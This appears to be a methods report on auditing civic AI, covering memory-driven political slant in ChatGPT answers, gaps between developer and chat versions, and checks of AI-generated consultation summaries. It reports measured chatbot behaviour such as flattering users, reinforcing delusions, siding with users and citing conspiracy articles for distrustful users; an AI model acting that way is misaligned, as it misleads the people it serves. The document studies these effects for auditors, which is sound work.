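Test accounts let the product build its own memory of each user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used three new ChatGPT accounts, two with different political personas and memory on, and a third with memory off. With only one account per persona, a difference in the answers could come from the account rather than the persona, so it is better to open several accounts for each. CyberScoop reports that the nonprofit States United Democracy Center asked Google's AI basic election questions from private browsing windows and from accounts with a history of visiting election-sceptical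 websites. Test accounts can also isolate the effect of earlier messages, as in *AI Pandering* (2026), where language models with political personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok.

Invented profiles can exaggerate differences as well as miss them. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people paste questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and return the answers. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the developer interface but only 35% in people's accounts. When the models were given invented profiles, their answers tended to vary even more than those from real accounts. The study used only 13 questions because people in a pilot dropped out of longer surveys. It also didn't compare accounts with memory on and off, so other product features may explain some of the variety.

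These methods work best together. A council could use invented profiles to find which details change its chatbot's answers, then ask a smaller number of residents to check whether the same thing happens in their accounts.

### The developer interface and the consumer product

Results from the developer interface may not hold for the chat product, even when the model has the same name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested this in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) with two ChatGPT models, 4o and 5. For the developer interface, they used the versions that OpenAI offers for studying the chat product. Another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Each ChatGPT model had 14 conversations of 20 turns through the developer interface and 14 in the chat product, where research assistants copied the messages by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour,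 such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in the chat product, and suggested outside help a fortieth as often. ChatGPT-5, by contrast, behaved slightly worse in the chat product. An auditor therefore can't estimate how a chat product behaves by adjusting developer-interface results by a fixed amount.

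Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for the developer version of ChatGPT-5 with August results from another benchmark on the same 14 openings. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. The study was small, did not cover politics and used temporary chats without memory, so it can't be used to estimate the size of any gap in political framing. But it shows that auditors need to record the date of the test and which version of the product they tested.

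In a larger comparison with similar results, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat products, with memory off. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average in the chat products, and answers to repeated questions agreed less often. One test measured whether a model takes the user's side in a personal conflict, whichever side that is. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 28 points more agreeable on this test in the chat product.

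Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to reproduce the products by adding publicly circulating copies of the products' hidden instructions to the developer requests. This made repeated answers about as variable as in the products, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. They couldn't confirm that the products and the developer requests used the same model, which may explain some of the gap. The cause matters little to an auditor, since residents use the product either way.

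### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

The fullest test of political framing in real accounts is the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of ChatGPT. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, the group recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine). Participants first answered questions about their politics, and the researchers did not share the answers with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT a set of questions from their own accounts.

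The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as which Senate candidate a Texan should support if their main concern is the cost of living. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants could read every answer and hide any part before the researchers saw it.

Two judge models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were given the four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which had used memory. Using judges from two companies protects against errors particular to one company's model, but not against errors both models share.

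The researchers measured the difference in slant between an answer given with memory and one given without, then subtracted the difference between two answers given in the same setting. To see why the subtraction is necessary, suppose every answer scores either 0 or +1.

| | Memory has no effect | Memory has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of +1 with memory | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of +1 without memory | 50% | 25% |
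| Average gap, one answer from each setting | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Average gap, two answers from the same setting | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Gap left after subtraction | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first column, an auditor who asked once with memory and once without would find an average gap of half a point and might attribute it to memory, though it is entirely due to chance. One of Jain and colleagues' results has this problem. Students gave different ratings to explanations with and without their history about half the time, but each student saw only one of each. Two explanations without any history might also have received different ratings, especially as the request was to explain any one policy on the topic.

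In the Princeton audit, an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers from the same setting (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. Answers with memory also moved towards the participant's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average (p < 0.05).

The judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to voting-advice questions. Both came with memory on, but that would happen about one time in four even if memory made no difference. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the Algorithms+Elections Project's report quoted by Nieman Lab. The group found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and so suggests that the slant lies in emphasis. Counting the considerations in each answer would test that more directly.

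All these results are preliminary. When Princeton republished them on 18 November, the Algorithms+Elections Project still warned that the numbers might change as it refined the method and data. The finding about party direction is the less certain of the two main results.

### What a tenth of a point could mean

The group's first result measures the difference between answers with and without memory. The group describes it as showing that answers with memory contain more partisan slant, but the answer without memory may be the more slanted of the two. In one of the group's examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked how to vote. The answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory moved it towards both the user's party and the middle of the scale. In the other example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer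 that scored 0 without memory and −3 with it. The answer with memory was one of the two endorsements.

An average shift of 0.1 points can also arise in very different ways. One answer in ten might move by one point, which few readers would notice, or one in thirty might move by three points, as in the Michigan example. The second would be more worrying, and publishing the distribution of shifts would show which is closer to the truth.

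The 0.1 also doesn't measure how far a typical answer moves, and the shifts for individual users could well be larger. In the second column of the invented example, memory raises the average score by 0.5 points, from 0.25 to 0.75, but the gap left after subtraction is only 0.25 because chance differences mask part of the shift. With scores like these, a remaining gap of 0.1 would mean that memory had moved the average by about 0.3 points. The real scores have more possible values, so the conversion would be different.

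Even so, the effect of one such answer on a voter is probably tiny. The one-sided search summaries that Xu and colleagues tested moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. If a wholly one-sided summary counts as 3 on the judges' scale and effects shrink in proportion to slant, a slant of a tenth of a point would move attitudes by about 0.013 points. That proportionality is an assumption, and the Princeton audit didn't measure what participants thought after reading the answers. Someone who asks about politics every week would also be nudged the same way many times.

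A slant that follows the user's party pushes Democrats and Republicans apart, so it would largely cancel out in an election result. It is more of a problem for a citizens' assembly, whose members need to understand each other's reasons. If memory shifts the slant equally for both parties, it widens the gap between the answers they receive by 0.20 standard deviations.

### Helpful and distorting personalisation

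Some differences between the answers users get are desirable. A resident who struggles with long sentences should get short ones, and a resident in the north of the city should hear about the buses there. Treating every difference as a fault would make a council's chatbot less useful, so an auditor needs to separate changes in how an answer explains the issue from changes in which considerations it includes.

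| What the system knows | Helpful adaptation | Distorting adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| The user prefers plain language | Shorter sentences with the same considerations | Leaving out one side's arguments to save space |
| The user lives in the north of the city | Prices and bus routes for that area | No mention of pollution in other areas |
| The user said that bills matter most | Costs first and in more detail | No mention of air quality |
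| The user seems to be conservative | Hardly any, in an explanation of a policy | Only the arguments that conservatives usually make |

Stated priorities are the hardest case. Someone who asks how to vote and says that drug prices matter most has told the system what to weigh, so concentrating on drug prices respects their request. It is different when the system infers the priority from an old conversation. The user may have changed their mind since then, and they can't object to the inference if they don't know about it.

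The same kind of adaptation can help in one setting and harm in another. Citing a newspaper the user likes could be convenient. But Hagar also tested a memory saying that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24% without it. OpenAI's three models never cited these articles. Citing an article isn't endorsing it, but a person who already suspects fraud is poorly served by a system that finds them more material of this kind.

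To test for distortion, an auditor can list the considerations every resident should hear about and count how often each one appears in answers to each type of user. Suppose nine in ten answers to the parent of a child with asthma mention air quality, compared with two in ten answers to someone who drives to work. Most answers to the driver leave out one of the main reasons for the charge, and the parent may be missing one of the main objections, even though both might find their answers relevant. If both get the full list in a different order, the difference is much less serious, though order can influence people too.

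### One frame for everyone or one for each

If a chatbot gives every resident the same answer, everyone who relies on it may miss whatever that answer leaves out. Tailoring the answers may mean that residents arrive at a public meeting with different ideas of what the argument is about. Auditors worry about both problems, and fixing one can make the other worse. Nehring and colleagues point out that people who differ politically have traditionally come across each other's views by chance, in public places and in varied sources of information. A chatbot that echoes its user provides fewer such encounters.

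A score for consistency across users can't show whether a chatbot's framing is biased. A chatbot with the same bias towards every user would get a perfect score, while one that gave drivers and cyclists different but equally accurate examples would lose points. A score that rewarded variety would favour a chatbot that tells each user what they want to hear.

It helps to check whether differences in framing follow the user's politics, because they can also be random. For example, a council could have its chatbot give everyone the same core list of considerations and choose at random which one to open with and explain in most detail. Drivers and cyclists would then get the same mix on average, but neighbours comparing notes would still find they had learned different things. In the slant model, this adds random variation but no user effect.

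That arrangement has drawbacks. A resident who asks about bills may get an answer that opens with air quality, and someone has to decide what belongs on the core list. The council could let people choose the emphasis, but many would probably choose the considerations they already cared about. A common core is easier to justify for a citizens' assembly than for private use, because the members have to discuss the issue with each other and can raise their own concerns.

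## Checking how consultation responses are sorted and summarised

If a council receives 20,000 responses from residents about a congestion charge, few officials will read more than a small fraction of them. Most will instead see an AI-generated list of themes with a count beside each, or an AI-generated summary a few paragraphs long.

The sorting and summarising of consultation responses is in one respect easier to audit than a chatbot's answers. The responses are all on file, so an auditor can compare them with the system's output. An auditor checking a chatbot's answer about congestion charges has no complete list of what a good answer might have mentioned.

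### Themes first, then labels

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator, a government team that builds software for departments, developed Consult to analyse these responses. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, developed another tool, CAT. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how it works.

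Both tools first propose a list of themes from the responses to a question, and officials can add, remove, merge or reword themes. Language models then label each response with every listed theme it mentions, and officials get a count for each theme. CAT goes through the responses several times in different random orders before proposing a list, and it assigns a theme to a response only if most of several model runs agree.

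Missing a theme in the first step is more serious than mislabelling a response, because it affects everyone who raised that theme rather than changing a count by one, and careful labelling can't correct it. The Department for Transport cites an earlier study in which a model had to do both steps alone. The model's labels never scored above 0.45 out of 1 when compared with human labels, largely because it could not assign themes it had missed.

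The list also frames the results. If it includes "cost to drivers" but nothing about buses, the software may count night workers who have no bus as objecting to paying. The officials who approve the list usually work on the policy, so they know the subject well but may be attached to the proposal. An auditor should therefore compare the software's original list with the approved one.

### Scoring the labels

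Both UK evaluations compare the tool's labels with a person's using F1, the score Röttger and colleagues used to check their judge model. F1 combines precision (the share of the tool's labels that the person also chose) and recall (the share of the person's labels that the tool found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a resident writes that the charge is too expensive and that no buses run at night:

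- The reviewer chooses "cost" and "night buses", and the tool chooses only "cost".
- Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67.

The evaluators calculate this for each response and take the average.

The Incubator for AI tested Consult on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about reforming health and disability benefits. 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers independently checked the same 17,000 responses, and their labels had an F1 of 0.710 against each other. In the second phase, one reviewer checked each of the remaining 70,738 responses, and Consult's labels had an F1 of 0.816 against the reviewer's. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of responses, and the pairs in the first phase gave identical labels on 65%. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's labelling is at least as good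 as a human process.

### The advantage of going first

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Every reviewer, including both members of each pair, started with Consult's labels on the screen and changed the ones they disagreed with. Suppose two reviewers each randomly change the labels on 20 responses out of 100. Each still agrees with the tool on 80, but they agree with each other on only about 64 (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), because each has mostly changed responses that the other left alone. The tool would score about 16 points above the human baseline, even though random changes are no evidence of whether its labels were right.

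Real reviewers don't make changes at random. When both correct the same mistake, they agree with each other and not with the tool, so the comparison gives some information. But a tool can score higher in this comparison without being any better than a person.

The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes in between. The evaluation's annex suggests how much this could matter. The Incubator for AI ran the same two phases on responses submitted through a campaign website. In the first phase, despite its head start, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly below their score of about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer.

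The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging, but such a large jump needs an explanation. The theme list may have improved, or the second set of reviewers may have been more willing to accept what they saw. Either way, scores from one phase are a poor baseline for scores from the other.

Reviewers also worked quickly, taking a median of 19 seconds per response. Responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which take roughly eight seconds to read. That leaves little time to check a list averaging eight common themes, plus the rarer ones. But reviewers were paying some attention, since they spent longer on longer responses, added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498.

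CAT provides a better test because people labelled some of the responses from scratch, without seeing the tool's output:

| | People labelled from scratch | People edited CAT's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Average precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Average recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Average F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Precision differs most between the two columns. On average, people working from scratch did not choose 29% of the labels that CAT assigned, whereas people who could see CAT's labels removed only about 4%. People may be accepting labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves, a risk known as anchoring, which the Department for Transport acknowledges. But the two columns come from different consultations, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap.

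An F1 of 0.75 is a reasonable result, because labelling is partly a matter of judgement. Where several people had labelled the same responses, CAT generally agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. A council can run this kind of test on its own consultation by having two people label a few hundred responses without seeing the tool's labels. The auditor then compares all three sets of labels, using the same responses and theme list.

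Precision and recall also show how far a count may be off. Suppose CAT assigns a theme to 1,000 responses, with a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.90 for that theme. About 710 of the labels are right, and those make up 90% of the responses that mention the theme, so the true number is about 710 ÷ 0.90, or 789. CAT gives officials a margin of error for each theme's share, but it covers only the variation from analysing a different sample of responses. For a theme found in 20% of 100,000 responses, the margin would be about a quarter of a percentage point either way, even if a fifth of the labels were wrong.

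### Themes that are missing or rare

The Department for Transport also tested whether CAT could find themes unaided. People had identified 165 themes across 11 questions, and CAT found 124 of them (75%), with the share ranging from 57% to 85% by question. Only half of the themes CAT proposed matched a human one. The evaluation does not show whether the rest were themes people had overlooked, points they had considered too minor to list, or themes CAT had made up. A judge model decided which themes matched, and it also makes mistakes.

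In live consultations, CAT found 90% of the themes on the final list. But reviewers had made that list by editing CAT's own, so a theme that both CAT and the reviewers missed would not lower the score. Reviewers also read a random sample of responses to look for missing themes, but how much this helps depends on the sample size. If one response in 100 raises a concern, a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99 to the power of 100), and it takes about 300 responses to bring that chance below 5%. As a sensible precaution, CAT also produces a separate list of rare themes that could matter for policy.

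Consult's evaluation is less informative about rare themes. Reviewers could mark a response "none of the above" if it made a substantive point that the list didn't cover, and they did so for 4.5% of responses. The Incubator for AI takes this as reassurance that the list had no major gaps. It is some reassurance, but 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, which could be thousands of unrelated remarks or include several themes missing from the list. An auditor would have to read them to find out.

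The Incubator for AI also ranked the themes by how often they appeared, once using Consult's labels and once using the reviewers'. Themes moved by half a place on average between the two rankings, and only 4 out of 140 moved more than two places. The comparison left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, because small changes in their counts can move them a long way in the ranking. Leaving them out is reasonable for judging the overall picture, but it means the test does not show whether Consult correctly counted a concern raised by, for example, 200 out of 5,000 people (4%).

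### Checking for bias by viewpoint

Both evaluations tested for bias by comparing groups of respondents. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who said they had a health condition or disability and 0.815 for people who said they did not. Reviewers marked "none of the above" on 4.4% of responses from each group. For CAT, the Department for Transport compared labelling accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, and found no consistent differences. The department used 3,612 responses from paid online participants, only 11 of whom were aged 70 or over. The check did not cover how CAT generates themes.

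These checks are worthwhile because models may understand some people's writing less well than others'. But they don't show whether a tool treats supporters and opponents of a proposal equally. For example, a tool might read "I would support the charge if carers were exempt" as plain support. If it made that mistake equally often for disabled and non-disabled people, the F1 scores for the two groups would match, but the consultation would appear more favourable than it was. CAT's reviewers found that it had misread the sentiment of some responses.

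Many consultations ask people whether they support a proposal before asking for comments. An auditor can use those answers to separate supporters' responses from opponents', then compare precision, recall and the share of "none of the above" between the two groups.

### Measuring coverage in a written summary

Labels are easy to count, but a written summary needs a different measure. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) proposes measuring each participant's coverage, which is how closely the nearest part of the summary matches what that person said.

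The calculation uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If e(i) is the embedding of what participant i wrote and s(j) is the embedding of the summary's j-th sentence, then:

coverage of participant i = the largest value of cos(e(i), s(j)) over all sentences j

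Here are invented scores for three residents and a two-sentence summary:

| Resident's response | "Many people expect cleaner air" | "Some worry about the cost of driving" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The air outside the school will improve" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "I can't afford to pay to get to work" | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "The council made up its mind months ago" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

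Mahajan counts a participant as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. In this example, the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the cut-off is 0.34 and the third resident counts as excluded.

Mahajan applied the measure to Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy, in which 11,383 people answered up to 26 questions. The government used several language models to classify the responses, had people review the results at several stages, and published a summary of each topic. Mahajan audited the six-sentence summaries of two topics: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. The analysis covered 5,253 responses from 2,861 people, most of whom had responded on both topics.

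In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, both official summaries did worse than a random baseline. Mahajan repeatedly picked six participants at random and used their responses as a summary. On education, average coverage was 0.565 with these random summaries and 0.514 with the official one, which is 9.1% lower. On trust, the official summary was 8.0% lower. The cut-off excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. It excluded 88.1% of one group, whose responses expressed distrust of technology and its oversight.

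### How far to trust the Canadian figures

In a later abstract of the study, Mahajan reports that the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, whereas they had scored lower than random participants in the first comparison. Whether the new difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The first comparison used single summary sentences and whole responses, which could be much longer. Participants' texts also resemble each other in style, since most are informal and many are in the first person, and embeddings reflect some of that style as well as the meaning. The original shortfalls of 9.1% and 8.0% are therefore poor evidence that the summaries failed.

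The overall exclusion rates aren't informative either, because the choice of cut-off largely determines them. In a normal distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation below the average, whatever the average is. If a better summary raised the coverage of all three residents in the example by 0.2, the cut-off would also rise by 0.2 and the third resident would still be excluded.

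Mahajan also extracted key phrases from the responses and found that 13.2% of them appeared in the education summary and 18.2% in the trust summary, while about 80% of the phrases in the summaries came from participants. Any short, accurate summary would show this pattern, because participants on each topic used more than 2,200 different key phrases and six sentences have to leave most of them out. The April paper nevertheless calls the pattern inconsistent with good-faith compression.

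The differences between groups are more informative. Mahajan used software to sort the responses into groups with similar content, and a language model to name them:

| Group | Topic | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
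| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Rejection of AI | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills | Education | 335 | 0.0% |

The groups stayed in the same order when Mahajan moved the cut-off, and the same groups were worst covered with other embedding models. So the choice of cut-off doesn't explain why low coverage is concentrated in a few groups.

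Mahajan sees a pattern of summaries leaving out dissent. The two worst-covered groups fit this pattern, but other groups don't. Hardly anyone in the group sceptical of AI in education was excluded, while half of the group that wanted transparency and regulation was excluded. The trust summary has sentences on transparency and strict regulation, and one that mentions strong scepticism, so that group's low coverage may have more to do with wording than with missing ideas.

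The shortest fifth of responses also had coverage about 0.04 lower than the rest, after adjusting for other features of the text. Among the 2,392 people who responded on both topics, 154 were excluded on both, whereas about 54 would be expected if exclusion on one topic were unrelated to exclusion on the other. AI summaries may consistently overlook some citizens, as Mahajan worries, but people who write tersely or distrust technology in general would probably get low scores on both topics even with a fair summary.

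The study also can't show that AI caused the gaps, because people helped produce the official summaries and the study had no human-written summary to compare them with. Mahajan treats low coverage as a reason to investigate rather than proof of exclusion, which seems right. An auditor can read the 50 responses with the lowest coverage and check whether the summary mentions their points.

The later abstract reports that summaries of the same length made from participants' own sentences covered responses better on average, and also did better on the worst-covered responses. This held even when they were tested on responses not used to choose the sentences. Better coverage was therefore possible without a longer summary, although a set of extracts may be harder to read.

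### Unusual opinions

Another way to test a summary is to ask people whether it represents them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced a dataset for this called DeliberationBank, which is separate from DeliberationBench. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance, and five models summarised them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.

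General-purpose judge models were poor substitutes for these raters. On the same rating task, their scores never correlated above 0.4 with the raters' scores. A small model trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48, which still accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. Some of the shortfall must come from the human ratings, because only one person gave each rating and people differ in how generously they score. Even so, a council shouldn't rely on a judge model to predict whether residents would feel represented.

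The researchers used the trained model to score summaries by 18 language models, and defined minority opinions in two ways. For two of the questions, they asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who said yes had representation scores up to 0.08 lower than the rest for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 lower for one about how AI had changed their lives. They also used software to find responses unlike the others. Across all ten questions, these responses scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen responses differed from the rest by only 0.001.

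The two definitions picked out mostly different people. Someone who writes "I'm not sure tariffs will help" may feel alone in that view even though many others say the same, and someone with a very unusual argument may not realise it is unusual.

A gap of 0.036 is small, but it is about half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models (about 0.07). It isn't necessarily a fault, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will cover rare views more briefly. The trained judge may also be worse at recognising unusual arguments that a summary does mention. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to check whether the summaries left out the minority arguments or just mentioned them briefly.

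### Speaking order, language and party

A summary might also favour the comments the model read first. The introduction to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among the study's findings, but the test showed no consistent effect. The researchers gave two models up to 1,000 comments at a time, and the summaries represented comments from the middle of the list about as well as those at either end.

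Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, got a different result for longer texts. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Speaking order had only a weak effect on GPT-5's summaries, but Anthropic's two models favoured early speakers. Two small open-weight models favoured late speakers and left out many from the middle. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not change these patterns.

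The two studies don't contradict each other, because speeches are much longer than survey comments and the researchers measured representation differently. An auditor can easily test for the problem by shuffling the responses, summarising them again and checking whether the new summary includes different points.

The European study's method is also useful for audits, because similarity scores can miss serious errors. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a short invented debate about office spending. On a standard similarity measure, an accurate summary scored 0.79, a summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.72, and a fair paraphrase scored only 0.62. Mahajan's coverage measure probably has the same weakness, since "the charge will clean the air" and "the charge will not clean the air" share most of their words.

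To avoid this problem, Cunningham and colleagues had a separate model read only the summary and extract each speaker's position, arguments and proposals, which they then compared with the speaker's original speech. With this method, the swapped summary's score fell to 0.50, below the paraphrase's 0.56. Three people checked the extracts for 30 speakers and found them accurate 96% of the time. An auditor of a consultation could do the same for organisations named in a summary, or for groups such as bus drivers and shopkeepers.

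The summaries also represented speeches in less widely used languages less faithfully, even when the models worked from official English translations. Some of this may come from meaning lost in translation, or from the similarity measure being less reliable in those languages. Anthropic's models included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. The difference was mostly in how much of a speech the summary included, not how accurately it reported the speech. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries reduced the order effect but did not remove the differences between languages or parties.

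### Which questions reach the experts

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls have a similar problem when participants propose hundreds of questions and the experts have time to answer only a few. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to audit which questions are chosen. The audit uses the same idea as the Generative Social Choice criterion, which voting theorists call justified representation. If there are n participants and time for k questions, any group of at least n ÷ k people with similar interests deserves a question about those interests.

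Most participants propose only one question, so De and colleagues estimate their interest in any other question from its cosine similarity to their own. Each participant's satisfaction with a selection is their similarity to the closest question in it, the same calculation as Mahajan's coverage. The software then looks for an omitted question that a large group would have preferred. For each proposed question, it sets a similarity threshold and counts the people who are above it for that question but at or below it for every selected question. It repeats this with different thresholds and keeps the largest group it finds.

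score = size of the largest such group × k ÷ n

A score below 1 means the moderator has not passed over any group large enough to deserve a question. Suppose 200 people take part in an assembly on a congestion charge and there is time for ten questions, so a group of 20 deserves one. If 26 people would have preferred a question about night buses to any the moderator chose, the score is 26 × 10 ÷ 200, or 1.3, and the selection fails. If the largest such group has 12 people, the score is 0.6 and the selection passes.

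De and colleagues applied the test to past events on democratic reform and AI. They compared the questions moderators had chosen with questions software had picked from participants' own and with new questions written by language models. Both automated methods generally represented participants better than the moderators did, and neither was always better than the other.

This result is only limited evidence that moderators chose badly. The software that picked from participants' questions was designed to maximise its score on this test, so a moderator choosing from the same questions could at best have tied with it. Moderators may also have wanted questions that were clear, that the panel could answer, or that would start a useful argument. One question is only a rough guide to what a person cares about, and the similarity measure makes mistakes. When the researchers tried it on pairs of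 questions from the website Quora, it scored a pair with the same meaning higher than a pair with different meanings about 87% of the time.

The test has a clear advantage over Mahajan's cut-off, because the size a group needs to deserve representation doesn't depend on how everyone else scored. By the same principle, about 460 people would deserve a sentence in the Canadian summary on trust, which covered 2,757 responses in six sentences. The group that distrusted technology and its oversight had 193 people, too few to deserve a sentence alone. Together with the 321 who rejected AI, it would have been large enough, provided that one sentence could have represented both groups better than the summary's existing sentence about scepticism did.

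## Measuring whether arguments and opinions become more alike

Even a summary that represents every consultation response faithfully can give officials a narrow range of arguments if the responses themselves have become alike. If half the residents who write about a congestion charge ask a chatbot for help, the council may receive hundreds of letters that make much the same arguments. To test for this, an auditor needs a measure of variety and a baseline, such as letters about a similar scheme from before chatbots were common.

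### Three measures of variety

The easiest measure to compute is average similarity. Software turns each text into an embedding, calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of texts and takes the average. A high average indicates that the texts are alike in some respect, but it doesn't identify which one.

An auditor can instead count distinct ideas. People or a judge model group texts that have the same meaning, and the auditor counts the groups. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies this to longer answers by splitting each one into claims and grouping the claims by meaning. A plain count ignores how common each idea is, so an idea found in one letter counts as much as an idea found in all the others.

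The effective number corrects for this. Ecologists use it to measure the variety of species in a habitat, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes it as the number of distinct, equally common elements in a population. If p(i) is the share of answers that use frame i, then:

effective number = exp(−Σ p(i) × ln p(i))

The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when it is harder to guess which frame the next answer will use. Here are invented results for two chatbots, each of which answered a question about the charge ten times:

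| Main frame | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 7 | 3 |
| Air quality | 1 | 3 |
| Household bills | 1 | 2 |
| Night buses | 1 | 2 |
| Distinct frames | 4 | 4 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| Effective number | 2.6 | 3.9 |

For chatbot A, traffic contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25 to the entropy and each of the other three frames contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23, for a total of 0.94. The effective number of frames is the exponential of that total, about 2.6. For chatbot B, the two more common frames contribute 0.36 each and the other two contribute 0.32 each, for a total of 1.37 and an effective number of about 3.9. Both chatbots used four frames, but chatbot A's answers are about as varied as if it had used only two or three equally often.

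An auditor should also report the share of answers that use the most common frame, because that share can differ widely between sets of answers with similar effective numbers of frames. If five answers are about traffic and five are about air quality, the effective number is 2.0 and half of residents would get the traffic answer. If eight are about traffic, one is about air quality and one is about bills, the effective number is 1.9, but four in five residents would get the traffic answer.

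The count and the effective number also depend on the sample size and the codebook. A hundred letters will contain more rare ideas than ten, and a coder who treats asthma and exhaust fumes as separate frames will find more variety than one who files both under health. Comparisons only make sense between samples of the same size that were coded in the same way.

### Similar texts and real agreement

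None of these measures shows whether people agree:

| Measure | What it can mistake for agreement |
|---|---|
| Average similarity | A shared question, format or writing style. Letters for and against the charge use many of the same words |
| Number of distinct ideas | Broad categories or a small sample. Two people who dispute whether traffic will fall count as sharing an idea |
| Effective number | The popularity of one frame, which people may be using to argue opposite sides |

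The measures can also miss agreement. Two residents who both want exemptions for carers might write such different letters that the software finds little in common between them.

To measure agreement, an auditor has to ask people for their positions and see how widely they vary. A chatbot can influence those positions without bringing them closer together. Suppose three residents rate the charge 20, 50 and 80 out of 100. A slanted chatbot that raises every rating by 5 points leaves the residents as far apart as before. A chatbot that moves each rating a tenth of the way towards 60 produces ratings of 24, 51 and 78, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 60 points to 54. Only the second chatbot makes opinions more alike, although it raises the average by just 1 point, compared with 5 for the first.

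### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that chatbots give similar answers. The study had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests came from real chatbot conversations and included writing a motto or a product description. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

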